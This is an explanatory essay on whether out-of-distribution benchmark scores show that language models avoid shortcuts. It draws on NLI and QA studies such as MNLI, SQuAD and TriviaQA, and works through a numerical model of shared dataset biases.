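# Can out-of-distribution benchmarks show that large language models are robust?

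## What an out-of-distribution score is used to claim

Developers test a language model on a benchmark, a fixed set of items with known answers, and count how many it gets right. They usually want to know whether the model will do as well on inputs outside the benchmark. To argue that it will, they often test it on a second dataset for the same task, taken from a different source than its training data. Researchers call this an out-of-distribution (OOD) test, and many treat a high score on it as evidence that the model is robust. But a model can also score well on both datasets by using a trick that happens to work on both.

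### Held-out tests and what they miss

In the older practice, a researcher collects items from one source, splits them at random, trains the model on the larger part and tests it on the rest. This is called an in-distribution (ID) test because the test items, though new to the model, come from the same source as the training items. "Distribution" means how often the source yields each combination of input and answer, and a random split makes those frequencies the same in both parts, apart from chance differences. An ID test detects a model that has only memorised its training items.

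A test on held-out items from the same source as the training data does not reveal a shortcut, which is a rule that gives the right answer on many items of a dataset but not on all valid items of the task. The feature of the input that the rule uses is its cue. If a cue points to the right answer on 80% of the items in a source, it will do so on about 80% of both the training items and the held-out items, and a model that follows it will score about equally well on both.

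*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy task in which a neural network has to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules fit those pictures: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). A network using any of these rules would pass an in-distribution test. The network learned to use location, and its accuracy fell to chance when the stars and moons appeared in other corners.

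This can happen even when the proper signal is strong, as Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) found in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*. They trained a simple classifier to separate handwritten digits into two groups, and added a two-valued feature to each image to stand in for background colour. The digits alone were enough to separate the training images perfectly. Even so, the more closely colour agreed with group during training, the worse the classifier did on test images where the researchers had reversed the link.

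The same thing has happened outside the laboratory. Geirhos and colleagues describe a pneumonia detector that did well on X-rays from a number of hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. The model had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then predict fairly well using each hospital's pneumonia rate. Scans from elsewhere exposed the problem, which held-out scans from the same hospitals could not do. The argument for OOD testing is that a new source may break the link between the cue and the answer, although any particular source may not.

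### Two tasks and a shortcut for each

Much of the evidence on shortcuts in language models comes from two tasks. One is natural language inference (NLI), in which the model reads sentence A (the premise) and sentence B (the hypothesis) and decides whether A implies B (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) introduced a standard NLI dataset, MultiNLI or MNLI, whose premises come from ten genres of American English, including telephone transcripts and travel guides. Crowdworkers, people who do small paid tasks online, read each premise and wrote three hypotheses: one that is definitely correct given the premise, one that might be correct, and one that is definitely incorrect. This gave 433,000 pairs.

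An invented item in this style:

> A: The committee approved the budget after a short debate.
> B: The committee did not approve the budget.

The answer is contradiction. A model can reach it by comparing the sentences, or by using the shortcut "if B contains *not*, answer contradiction". If A becomes "The committee rejected the budget" and B stays the same, the correct answer is entailment, but the shortcut still gives contradiction. Crowdworkers unintentionally made this cue useful, because negating a sentence is an easy way to write something definitely incorrect. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) found that negation is strongly associated with certain labels, and that a simple classifier can often predict the label from sentence B alone.

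In extractive question answering (QA), a model reads a passage and a question and has to mark the part of the passage that answers the question. The standard dataset is *SQuAD* (2016), for which Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues took 536 Wikipedia articles and had crowdworkers write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers, producing 107,785 questions. They split the articles at random into training, development and test sets, so the test questions are about articles that are not in the training set, but those articles also come from Wikipedia, and the same kind of crowdworker wrote the questions under the same instructions.

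Again an invented item:

> Passage: The Corrin bridge opened in 1932. A flood closed it for repairs in 1961.
> Question: When did the Corrin bridge open?

The shortcut "return the date nearest to the question's words" correctly gives 1932. But if the same question is asked about the passage "Work on the Corrin bridge began in 1928, and the first cars drove across in 1932", the shortcut gives 1928. *Think Twice* (Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues, 2023) examines seven such cues in SQuAD models, including distance from the question's words, the number of words that question and passage share, and the position of the answer, because SQuAD answers tend to be in the first two sentences. Such cues are also easy to learn. *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?* (2022) compares how easy three shortcuts are to learn, measured by how many bits it takes to encode the answers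 when each shortcut is available. Answer position was the easiest to learn on both SQuAD and NaturalQuestions, another QA dataset, except for the model RoBERTa on SQuAD.

### From one dataset to another

MNLI came with a modest OOD test. Williams and colleagues put only five of the ten genres in the training set and kept the other five for a "mismatched" test. Their strongest model scored 72.3% on the training genres and 72.1% on the new ones. This suggests excellent robustness to changes in the topic and style of the text. The test hardly varied how the hypotheses were written, because the same pool of workers wrote them for every genre, to nearly the same instructions.

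Talman and Chatzikyriakidis (2018), in *Testing the Generalization Power of Neural Network Models Across NLI Benchmarks*, reasoned that a model that had learned inference from one dataset should be able to do it on another. They trained six models on one dataset and tested them on another, using MNLI, SNLI (an older Stanford corpus whose premises are image captions) and SICK (built automatically from caption sentences). Accuracy fell by 24.9 points on average, but the drop depended heavily on the second dataset. BERT, a pretrained language model and the best of the six, scored 84.0% on MNLI, 80.4% on SNLI and 55.0% on SICK after training on MNLI.

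BERT would seem robust at natural language inference if SNLI were the OOD test, but not if SICK were. SNLI was collected in the same way as MNLI, so the small drop on SNLI is less impressive than it looks. The large drop on SICK is also hard to interpret, because Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suspect that SICK uses a narrower definition of contradiction, and a model should not be penalized for having learned a different one.

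Question-answering researchers also do this, training on SQuAD and testing on datasets such as TriviaQA, SearchQA, NaturalQuestions or *NewsQA* (2016), whose answers are also spans of a passage. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?*, observe that OOD performance is now such a standard measure of generalization that people use the two terms interchangeably. In their view, this practice assumes without argument that a dataset from a different source will reveal a model's shortcuts.

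Even the definition of a shortcut can lead readers to this assumption. Geirhos and colleagues describe shortcuts as rules that pass ID tests and fail OOD tests. A reader with only one OOD dataset may then conclude that any rule that passes it is not a shortcut. Mikula and colleagues give a safer definition, in which a feature is spurious if at least one valid item of the task does not fit it, whether or not any dataset contains that item. On this definition, good results on both ID and OOD data are necessary but not sufficient for a model to count as having learned robust features. Geirhos and colleagues also say that a good OOD test should have a clear shift in distribution, have a well-defined intended solution, and be difficult for most current models. A dataset could meet all these conditions and still be hard for an unrelated reason, with the useful cue as predictive as before.

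### Three claims under one word

Someone who reports a high OOD score and calls the model robust may be making any of these claims:

- (a) The deployment claim: accuracy will hold in a stated use, say, finding dates in the letters that an insurer receives.
- (b) The named-cue claim: the model does not rely on one particular cue, such as a negation word in sentence B.
- (c) The no-shortcut claim: the model relies on no shortcut at all.

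They need different evidence, and the first step in any assessment is to state which one is meant.

The deployment claim is about how a model performs in a particular setting. Nagarajan and colleagues, like much of the theoretical literature, define the ideal classifier as the one whose worst error over a stated class of distributions is smallest. This is the classifier $h$ that minimises $\max_{D \in \mathbb{D}} L_D(h)$, where $L_D(h)$ is its error rate on distribution $D$ and $\mathbb{D}$ is the class. The definition can't be applied until someone specifies what belongs to $\mathbb{D}$. For the insurer, it might be letters from each of its regional offices, and the natural evidence is a fair sample of those letters with the answers marked. A model can satisfy the deployment claim while relying heavily on a shortcut. For example, a classifier that recognises cows by the grass behind them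 works for a camera over a pasture but not for one in a barn.

Testing the claim that a model does not rely on a named cue requires items on which the cue gives the right answer and comparable items on which it does not, like the two versions of the committee example. The origin of the items hardly matters. If accuracy is about the same on both sets, the model probably does not rely on that cue. It may still rely on other cues, and the result does not show that it is competent, since a model that guesses at random would also have similar accuracy on both sets.

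The no-shortcut claim covers every valid item of the task, including items not yet written, so no finite list of successes can prove it, though one failure caused by a shortcut can refute it. Readers are most likely to take the bare sentence "the model generalises out of distribution" as making this claim. Even if the claim were true, it would not establish the deployment claim, because a model that uses no shortcuts can still fail on letters full of terms that were not in its training data.

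An OOD score is direct evidence of accuracy on the OOD dataset. It is not direct evidence for any of the three claims unless the dataset is itself a sample of the deployment data. Any further conclusion needs an argument about how the dataset relates to the claim.

### When nobody knows the training distribution

For the models in these studies, it was easy to tell ID data from OOD data. BERT had first learned general patterns of language from a large body of text. Researchers then fine-tuned it (trained it further) on the labelled items of one dataset. Almost everything it learned about the format and labels of NLI came from that dataset, which anyone could download and inspect. If researchers had fine-tuned the model on MNLI but not SNLI, MNLI was ID and SNLI was OOD.

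A large language model that answers questions straight from a prompt has no such single training dataset. Mikula and colleagues tested two early models of this kind, T0 and Flan-T5. T0's training mixture did not include SQuAD, while Flan-T5's mixture of more than 1,800 tasks did. The same SQuAD questions are therefore an unfamiliar dataset for T0 and an ID test for Flan-T5. We can tell only because we know what was in both mixtures. We don't know this for most commercial models, and their training data may even have included the test items themselves (contamination). Geirhos and colleagues suggest checking for a shift by training a classifier to tell the two datasets apart, but that requires a sample of both.

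Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, call comparing one training distribution with one test distribution "too coarse" for foundation models. They propose asking, for each stage of training, whether an input is unlikely under that stage's data, and so OOD for that stage. The stages are pretraining on raw text, fine-tuning on instructions with model answers, and later training on, for example, human preferences. A coding request in an odd format may be familiar from pretraining but not from instruction tuning. Failing on it would then suggest that the model has the knowledge but has trouble following instructions. This makes the question clearer, but as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, outsiders can often observe only part of the pretraining distribution, or none of it.

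Some test data still seems to be OOD for a model that has read much of the web. *Contextures* (2025), a thesis on representation learning, argues that the pretraining set is so large that a test sample of a kind absent from it is very unlikely, which leaves only subpopulation shift, where the same kinds of input appear in different proportions. This seems right for ordinary text but too strong as a general rule. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025), a survey, gives the example of a negative word that becomes slang for something good. Reweighting the old data would not produce the word's new label. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, adds that the task rule, the prompt style or the tools around a model can change even when the subject matter is familiar. It also warns that a model can look robust because the benchmark resembles its pretraining data.

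Researchers have found several ways around the problem, each with limitations. *At the Edge of Understanding* (2026) trains a model from scratch on TinyStories, a corpus of stories that GPT-4 wrote and that should contain practically no spelling mistakes. Misspelled words are therefore almost certainly OOD, but the result is for a toy model. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that handle images and text, estimates how much its unusual images overlap with the training corpora of open models. It concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of open models, and uses this to support treating such images as OOD for closed models too. This inference holds only to the extent that companies with closed models collect data the way open projects do, which is hard for outsiders to check.

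A third group defines OOD without reference to the training data. In one task, *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025) instructs a model to pretend ignorance of the Harry Potter books and then asks it which book a passage comes from. Passages of 10 to 64 words in a fixed template count as ID, and passages of 128 words, or a reworded template, count as OOD. The books and discussions of them are all over the web, so "OOD" here can only mean "unlike a stated reference set of prompts". That meaning is fine as long as the reference set appears next to the score, but the score doesn't show that the model has coped with something foreign to its training.

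Not knowing a model's training distribution weakens some robustness claims more than others. An insurer can still collect new letters, and a researcher can still write pairs in which *not* goes with entailment. It most weakens the common inference from "this dataset is different from the training data" to "the model has no shortcuts", because even the premise is now in doubt for a web-trained model.

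## How a bias shared by two datasets inflates the score

A shared bias is a link between a cue and the right answer that holds in both the training data and the OOD test. To see what it does to a score, split the test items into those that a given shortcut solves and the rest. Let $q$ be the share of items that the shortcut solves, $a$ the model's accuracy on those items and $b$ its accuracy on the others. Then

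$$\text{accuracy} = q \cdot a + (1-q) \cdot b.$$

Here $q$ is a property of the dataset, while $a$ and $b$ depend mostly on the model, as long as items of each kind are about equally hard across datasets. The model's shortcut reliance is $a - b$, the drop in its accuracy on items where the shortcut does not work.

### Two models and three sets of items

Suppose model M relies on a shortcut and gets 95% of items right where the shortcut works and 60% where it doesn't. Model N ignores the shortcut and gets 85% right on both kinds of item. The shortcut works on 80% of the items in the ID test, 75% in the OOD test and 20% in deployment.

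| Items | $q$ | M's accuracy | N's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ID test | 0.80 | 88% | 85% |
| OOD test | 0.75 | 86.25% | 85% |
| Deployment | 0.20 | 67% | 85% |

M's accuracy is $60 + 35q$, so M beats N whenever $q$ exceeds 25/35, or about 0.71. The value of $q$ is above that threshold in both tests but far below it in deployment. A developer who chooses by ID score picks M, and so does a more careful one who chooses by OOD score. In deployment, M's accuracy is 18 points lower than N's.

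The gap between M's two test scores doesn't reveal the problem either. M loses only 1.75 points from ID to OOD, because the loss is the change in $q$ (0.05) times M's reliance on the shortcut (35 points). A small loss can mean that the model hardly relies on the shortcut or that the new dataset hardly changes $q$, and someone who doesn't know $q$ can't tell which. *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning* derives a similar condition in a more general setting. A benchmark reliably tests whether a model has learned causal features only if the non-causal correlations are reversed, or weak enough, in the OOD data.

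We can measure $q$ in real datasets too. In *What Makes Reading Comprehension Questions Easier?*, Sugawara, Inui and colleagues (2018) checked how often the answer was in the passage sentence that shares the most words with the question. It was there for 76.3% of questions in SQuAD, 46.3% in NewsQA and 20.5% in the part of TriviaQA that they examined. BiDAF, a strong QA model of the time, gave exactly the right answer to 71.4% of the SQuAD questions whose answer was in that sentence and 56.6% of the others, or 67.9% overall.

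If the SQuAD model kept its two accuracies on NewsQA and TriviaQA, it would score 63.5% and 59.6%. So changing the dataset can change $q$ a lot for some cues. But no model would keep those accuracies, because the passages in NewsQA and TriviaQA are about five times as long as SQuAD's. Even when Sugawara and colleagues trained BiDAF on those datasets, it scored only 40.2% and 44.0%. A real drop from ID to OOD therefore reflects both the change in $q$ and a change in difficulty, so it doesn't measure reliance.

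When $q$ is close to 1, even a very low $b$ barely affects the score. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) examines the shortcut "if all the words of sentence B occur in sentence A, answer entailment". The MNLI training set has 2,158 pairs that support this rule and 261 that contradict it, so the rule is right on 89% of the pairs where it applies. *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (2019) compares BERT models with similar MNLI scores on pairs where the rule gives the wrong answer. Their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%, where guessing would give 50%. Fewer than one in a thousand MNLI training pairs contradict the rule. If such pairs are equally rare in the test set, a 50-point difference on them changes the overall score by about 0.03 points.

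### Why passing both tests is not enough

Mikula and colleagues treat fitting both the ID and the OOD data as necessary but not sufficient for a feature to be robust. A robust feature fits every valid item of the task, so it must fit both datasets. But a feature can fit both datasets and still fail on a valid item that neither contains.

Suppose every *when* question in both datasets comes with a passage that contains only one date. A model could then answer all of these questions correctly by following the rule "return the date." The rule fails on the passage about the Corrin bridge, which gives one date for the opening (1932) and another for the flood (1961), but neither dataset would contain a passage like that.

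More datasets help only if some of them contain items that break the rule. Ten OOD benchmarks collected in the same way may rule out no more shortcuts than one, so the differences between benchmarks matter more than the number a model passes. Most real cues have some exceptions in every dataset, so the formula with $q$ is more useful in practice than the strict argument about fit. The "necessary" half of that argument assumes that both datasets define the task in the same way, which may not be true of MNLI and SICK.

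### Where shared biases come from

The instructions that dataset creators give to crowdworkers are one source of shared bias. In *Don't Blame the Annotator*, Parmar, Mishra and colleagues (2022) examined the instructions for 14 language-understanding benchmarks, mostly QA datasets. Such instructions typically include a few example items. On average, 73% of the examples for a dataset followed a single word pattern, and the same pattern appeared in about 61% of the items that crowdworkers then wrote. For the dataset Quoref, 4 of the 11 examples asked for a name, as did 57% of the training questions and 60% of the test questions. When Parmar and colleagues collected new questions for two of the datasets without showing any examples, the pattern was much less common.

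Such a pattern makes one kind of question dominate both training and test sets, though it is not a shortcut in itself, since "What is the name of" doesn't reveal the name. After training on the full datasets, the smaller models scored on average 7% lower on questions without the pattern, and the larger ones 3% lower. But on DROP the smaller models scored higher on those questions, and the larger ones did so on three of six datasets.

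This is mainly evidence of bias shared by the training and test parts of one dataset. Parmar and colleagues point out that datasets for similar tasks often have different dominant patterns, so changing the dataset may well break the pattern. But CosmosQA, MultiRC, QASC and SciQA all have the same dominant pattern: questions that begin with *what* and an auxiliary verb, such as "What is" or "What did".

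For NLI there is better evidence that two datasets can share a bias. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* (2019) describes a model trained on SNLI that sees only sentence B. On MNLI, it beat the baseline of always giving the most common label by 10%. It did worse than that baseline on the other datasets compared, including SICK. So some of the cues in sentence B that predict the label in SNLI also predict it in MNLI, where crowdworkers had much the same job of writing one sentence for each label. This may partly explain why BERT, after training on MNLI, did so much better on SNLI than on SICK.

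Changing the source text alone does not remove cues of this kind. *Investigating Biases in Textual Entailment Datasets* (2019) reports that a classifier that sees only the hypothesis reaches 51% accuracy on MNLI's mismatched set, whose genres do not occur in the training data. Guessing would give about 33%, since the three labels are about equally frequent. The classifier could still use cues in the hypotheses because the new genres changed only the premises' source.

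In other cases the source text or the way people wrote the questions probably matters more. SQuAD's crowdworkers could see the paragraph while writing, which made it easy to reuse its words. NewsQA's question writers saw a headline instead, and TriviaQA's questions come from trivia and quizzes. These differences fit the falling share of questions whose answer is in the sentence most similar to the question. SQuAD's shorter passages also contribute, because even a random choice among about five sentences would be right fairly often.

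Datasets written by different people can still share a cue if their items have the same format. In extractive QA, the answer is always a piece of the passage, and the first words of the question often indicate what type of thing to look for. If the question begins with *when* and the passage has one date, the model doesn't need the rest of the question. Sugawara and colleagues gave BiDAF only the first two tokens (roughly, words) of each question, and its answer was still mostly right for 22.4% of questions in SQuAD, 29.7% in NewsQA and 20.0% in TriviaQA. The three datasets are fairly similar on this measure, although they differ greatly in word overlap. NewsQA could therefore be a reasonable OOD test for a SQuAD model that relies on word overlap, but a poor one for a model that reads the question's first words and looks for a date.

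Length is a cue that datasets can share by accident. *When Benchmarks Mislead* (Haroon, 2026) describes an Urdu fake-news dataset whose fake articles average 117 words and whose real ones average 35. The real articles tend to be short agency reports, and the fake ones long opinion pieces from misinformation sites. In a second Urdu dataset, both kinds of article average 160 to 170 words, so the rule "long means fake" fails there. If the second dataset had also consisted of such agency reports and opinion pieces, a model relying on that rule would have passed the OOD test.

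### What models learn from the "OOD" datasets

Counting cues shows that a shortcut is available in a dataset, but not that models learn to use it. To test that, one can train a model on a dataset that others use as an OOD test and check whether it learns the same shortcuts. Mikula and colleagues did this with RoBERTa-large, a pretrained model in the same family as BERT, and Štefánik and colleagues repeated the experiment with more datasets. Both groups tested their models on SQuAD's validation questions and compared performance on questions where a known SQuAD shortcut works with performance on questions where it doesn't.

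Štefánik and colleagues report the relative drop in accuracy between the two groups, averaged over the shortcuts:

| Training dataset | Average relative drop on SQuAD (%) |
|---|---|
| AdversarialQA | 2.79 |
| NewsQA | 3.09 |
| SQuAD | 3.17 |
| NaturalQuestions | 3.22 |
| TriviaQA | 15.28 |
| SearchQA | 16.21 |

Models that had never trained on SQuAD still had trouble when SQuAD's shortcuts stopped working, so training on a different dataset did not necessarily give a model different habits. Models trained on NewsQA and NaturalQuestions relied on the shortcuts about as much as the model trained on SQuAD, and those trained on TriviaQA and SearchQA relied on them about five times as much. In the earlier experiment, Mikula and colleagues found that every shortcut the model had learned from SQuAD was also learned from at least one other dataset. Only the model trained on AdversarialQA, whose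 questions people wrote to defeat an existing model, relied less than the SQuAD model on every shortcut for which the drop exceeded the human level.

The order of the four lowest figures means little, because they differ by only a few tenths and the same paper elsewhere reports an average drop of 3.93 rather than 3.17 for the SQuAD-trained RoBERTa-large. Much of that 3.93 comes from one cue, answer length, on which the drop is 12.08. The average over the other four cues is about 1.9. Mikula and colleagues found that people, too, agree less about where a long answer begins and ends.

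The two large figures may be partly due to something other than shared biases. A model trained on SearchQA's search-engine snippets may be bad at reading SQuAD passages, and this weakness may show most on the questions that are harder anyway. The same absolute drop is also a larger relative drop when accuracy starts low. And some of the habits may come from RoBERTa's pretraining, which all six models share, rather than from any of the QA datasets. The experiment is good evidence that the datasets share biases, but it does not show how much of each figure is due to them.

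A dataset that teaches a shortcut can still help expose it. The ranking of SQuAD-trained models on TriviaQA matched their reliance on shortcuts most closely. A cue that is right on 20% of items may be well worth learning if guessing is right on only 4%, but it still fails on the other 80%.

### Better OOD scores with more reliance on the cue

If OOD scores measured how little a model relies on shortcuts, a training method that raised the scores should also reduce that reliance. Mikula and colleagues checked this with three methods designed to make a model rely less on a specified cue. They applied each method to BERT-base, one cue at a time, and tested the resulting models on AdversarialQA, NaturalQuestions and TriviaQA.

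- *Resampling* repeats training items on which the cue fails until they are as common as those on which it works.
- *Learned mixin* trains the model alongside a deliberately biased model that has learned the cue, so that the main model has to account for what the biased one can't.
- *Confidence regularization* also uses a biased model, but only to find items that are easy to solve with the cue. The main model then learns to give less confident answers on those items.

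The clearest mismatch came when confidence regularization targeted the distance between the answer and the question's words. F1, which gives partial credit for overlapping words, rose by 7.5 points on NaturalQuestions, from 67.8 to 75.3, and by an average of 2.8 points over the three OOD datasets. Yet reliance on that cue, measured on SQuAD, also rose by 1.1 points. When the same method targeted words shared by the question and passage, the average OOD score rose by 1.5 points and reliance by 0.9.

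The other two methods reduced average reliance on the cues but also lowered the average OOD score. Resampling was the only method that reduced reliance on every cue, and its OOD score fell by 0.45 points. Learned mixin reduced reliance the most on average, and its OOD score fell by 5.31 points. Someone who chose among these methods by OOD score would have picked confidence regularization, which was the least dependable at reducing reliance on the cues.

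Mikula and colleagues take this as a sign that the datasets share biases. Relying more on a cue can raise a model's score on any dataset where the cue still works, and relying on it less can lower the score. This is plausible, but the details of the results suggest another explanation. Confidence regularization raised the NaturalQuestions score by 3.9 to 7.5 points, whichever of the six cues it targeted. A gain that hardly depends on the target may come from a general benefit of training a model to be less confident. Learned mixin often lowered accuracy on SQuAD too, so it may have damaged the model in ways unrelated to the cue. The researchers also ran each experiment only once, so a rise of 1.1 points in reliance could partly be chance. Even so, under any of these explanations, a higher OOD score doesn't show that a model relies less on the cue.

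The biases of NLI datasets are better known. *Don't Take the Premise for Granted* trained a model on SNLI and penalized it whenever a second classifier could predict the label from sentence B alone. With a strong penalty, accuracy rose by 11 points on SICK, where sentence B alone gives no noticeable help. It rose by less than one point on MNLI, which shares some of SNLI's biases, so a test on MNLI alone would have suggested that the method did almost nothing.

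All of these experiments use small models, fine-tuned on one dataset. RoBERTa-large has about 355 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), far fewer than current commercial models. Size seems to help, since the larger models tested by Parmar and colleagues had smaller gaps. In the tests by Mikula and colleagues, Flan-T5, trained on a mixture that included SQuAD, came close to the human level of reliance on the cues. But T0, which had also trained on many tasks, relied on them more than the models fine-tuned on SQuAD did. The arithmetic is the same for a model of any size, but $a - b$ would have to be measured again for a large model that answers from a prompt.

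### If the bias is also present in deployment

A developer may reply that a cue does no harm if it works in training, in the OOD test and in actual use. *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) finds that researchers' definitions of "spurious" conflict. Some definitions give the developer's reply some support, because they call a correlation spurious if it holds in the training data but not in the test data, so a bias that both datasets share would not count. Others treat a correlation as spurious unless it also holds under natural shifts, or in contexts that nobody has tested yet.

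For the deployment claim, (a), the reply is right. If the shortcut also solves 80% of the items in deployment, M gets 88% of them right and N gets 85%, so a user who cares only about average accuracy should prefer M. But the developer has to know $q$ for the deployment, which requires a sample of deployment data. In this example, $q$ also has to stay above 0.71 for M to stay ahead. An insurer could push $q$ below 0.71 in a week by redesigning its claim form, and people who profit from the model's mistakes have a reason to write letters on which the shortcut fails.

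The average also doesn't show whose letters a model gets wrong. Out of 100 letters with $q = 0.80$, M gets 12 wrong, and 8 of those are among the 20 on which the shortcut fails. N gets 15 wrong, but only 3 of them are in that group. If those 20 letters all come from one regional office, M gets 40% of that office's letters wrong. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) makes the related point that an average over a mixed set of examples in an OOD benchmark can hide failures on a subset of them.

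The reply doesn't support the claim that a model does not rely on a named cue, (b), or the claim that it relies on no shortcut at all, (c). M's reliance is 35 points whether the shortcut solves 20% of the deployment items or all of them. When the shortcut solves more of these items, relying on it causes fewer errors, and if $q$ reaches 1, deployment accuracy can't reveal the reliance at all. M would still fail on 40% of the items where the cue points the wrong way.

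## Checking whether a shifted dataset can reveal shortcuts

A second dataset can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut works less often there than in the training data. For a known cue, a researcher can check this by counting how often the cue points to the correct answer in each dataset. But nobody has a complete list of cues, so researchers also look for evidence of shortcuts in the scores of many models. They compare how models rank on the dataset with how they rank by shortcut reliance, check whether in-distribution accuracy predicts out-of-distribution accuracy, and search for groups of items where the usual relationship between the two doesn't hold.

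### Does the dataset rank models by their shortcut reliance?

If an OOD dataset is a good test of shortcut reliance, the models that score highest on it should rely on shortcuts least. Štefánik and colleagues checked this for the five datasets that others use as OOD tests of SQuAD models. They took five of the thirty most downloaded QA models on the model-sharing site Hugging Face and trained five more. The ten range from BERT-base to much larger models such as ELECTRA-large and T5-large.

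They ranked the models by their scores on each dataset, and again by their average rank on five known SQuAD shortcuts:

- the answer is close to words from the question;
- the answer contains a word from the question;
- the answer matches the question's rarer words;
- the answer contains the first name, place or other entity of the type that the question asks for;
- the answer has a typical length.

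They measured reliance on each shortcut by the relative drop in accuracy on SQuAD questions, as Mikula and colleagues had done.

To compare two rankings they used Kendall's tau. Take every possible pair of models. A pair agrees if both rankings put the same model ahead, and disagrees otherwise. With $C$ agreeing pairs, $D$ disagreeing pairs and no ties among $n$ models,

$$\tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}.$$

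Kendall's tau is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one reverses the other, and 0 when they agree on exactly half the pairs. Ten models make 45 pairs, so tau rises by about 0.04 for each pair on which the rankings switch from disagreeing to agreeing. The counts below are calculated from the ranks that Štefánik and colleagues report, and leave out pairs that tie in either ranking.

| Dataset | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | Tau |
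|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 4 | 0.81 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 5 | 0.76 |
| NewsQA | 38 | 5 | 0.75 |
| SQuAD (the ID test) | 37 | 6 | 0.70 |
| SearchQA | 27 | 16 | 0.25 |
| NaturalQuestions | 24 | 20 | 0.09 |

Elsewhere the paper gives 0.87 for TriviaQA and 0.78 for AdversarialQA, and the published version still contains both sets of figures. The reported ranks support 0.81 and 0.76.

On NaturalQuestions, the less reliant model ranked higher in 24 pairs and the more reliant one in 20, which is little better than chance. The ordinary SQuAD test did far better. The average ranking across many datasets had a tau of 0.76, below that of TriviaQA alone. Štefánik and colleagues conclude that one well-chosen OOD dataset can be a better test than a large set of them, but they could tell which dataset was well chosen only after measuring reliance directly.

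Tau also gives every pair of models equal weight, while a developer may only care about which model comes first. ELECTRA-large relied least on shortcuts on average, with a relative drop of 3.61%. T5-large, whose drop was 4.65%, ranked first on both NewsQA and NaturalQuestions. ELECTRA-large ranked first on only one of the five OOD datasets, SearchQA, even though SearchQA had a low tau.

With only ten models, tau between two unrelated rankings would still vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.25. The study therefore gives good evidence that four of the rankings are related to reliance, but no evidence that the SearchQA and NaturalQuestions rankings are. It doesn't show which of the top four is best, because TriviaQA and the SQuAD test differ by only two disagreeing pairs.

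The design may also favour the SQuAD test. Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on the same SQuAD questions they used for the ID test, so when a model fails on questions where a shortcut doesn't work, those failures also lower its ID accuracy. Some of the 0.70 therefore comes from using the same questions for both measurements. A fairer comparison would measure reliance on a separate set of questions.

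General ability could also explain part of the agreement. BERT-base and ELECTRA-base, two of the smaller models, took the last two places on average reliance and on SQuAD, TriviaQA, AdversarialQA and NewsQA. A dataset that measured only reading ability would correctly rank these two below the other models. It might fail to separate two equally able models when only one relies on a cue, which is the comparison where a developer most needs a robustness test.

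The average over five shortcuts also hides large differences between them. For distance from the question's words, tau is between 0.72 and 0.82 on the top four datasets. For answer length, on which every model had its largest drop, no dataset reaches 0.30 and NaturalQuestions is at −0.47. The same dataset can therefore be a reasonable test for one shortcut and useless for another, so it makes more sense to judge TriviaQA as a test for reliance on word distance than as a test for shortcuts in general. These figures also cover only shortcuts that someone has already described.

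Štefánik and colleagues suspect that SearchQA and NaturalQuestions did so badly because of their formats. SearchQA's passages contain markers between search snippets, and those of NaturalQuestions contain references within the text, so a model's score may depend on how well it handles these. NaturalQuestions may have done badly for a more mundane reason. Štefánik and colleagues link to a version that Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Natural Questions* describes as pairs of a question and a text. The card's example pairs a short question with a whole paragraph and marks no short answer within it, so it is unclear what they compared the models' answers with. The 0.09 may reflect this version more than NaturalQuestions in general.

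### Does the link between cue and answer weaken enough?

A ranking study needs a list of shortcuts and a measure of each. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, start from the data instead. They call a benchmark misspecified if the shift from ID to OOD data lacks the kind of change that would lower the accuracy of a model that uses a shortcut. A model can then use every correlation in its training data and still do well on the OOD test.

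The Stanford HAI article *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) describes a model that learned to detect collapsed lungs from X-rays. Many of the positive images showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after diagnosis. A model that relies on the tube will miss patients who haven't been treated yet. Testing it on X-rays taken before treatment would expose this shortcut, but testing it on X-rays of treated patients from a second hospital would not, however different the scanner.

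A shifted dataset can expose a shortcut only if the link between cue and answer reverses or becomes weak enough, according to *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*. For models M and N, the link was weak enough when $q$, the share of items that the shortcut solves, fell below about 0.71. An OOD dataset with $q = 0.72$ has a weaker link than the training data but still ranks the wrong model first.

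The threshold also depends on the models. If N got only 80% right instead of 85%, it would score higher only if $q$ were below 0.57. So a dataset can meet the condition for one pair of models but not for another.

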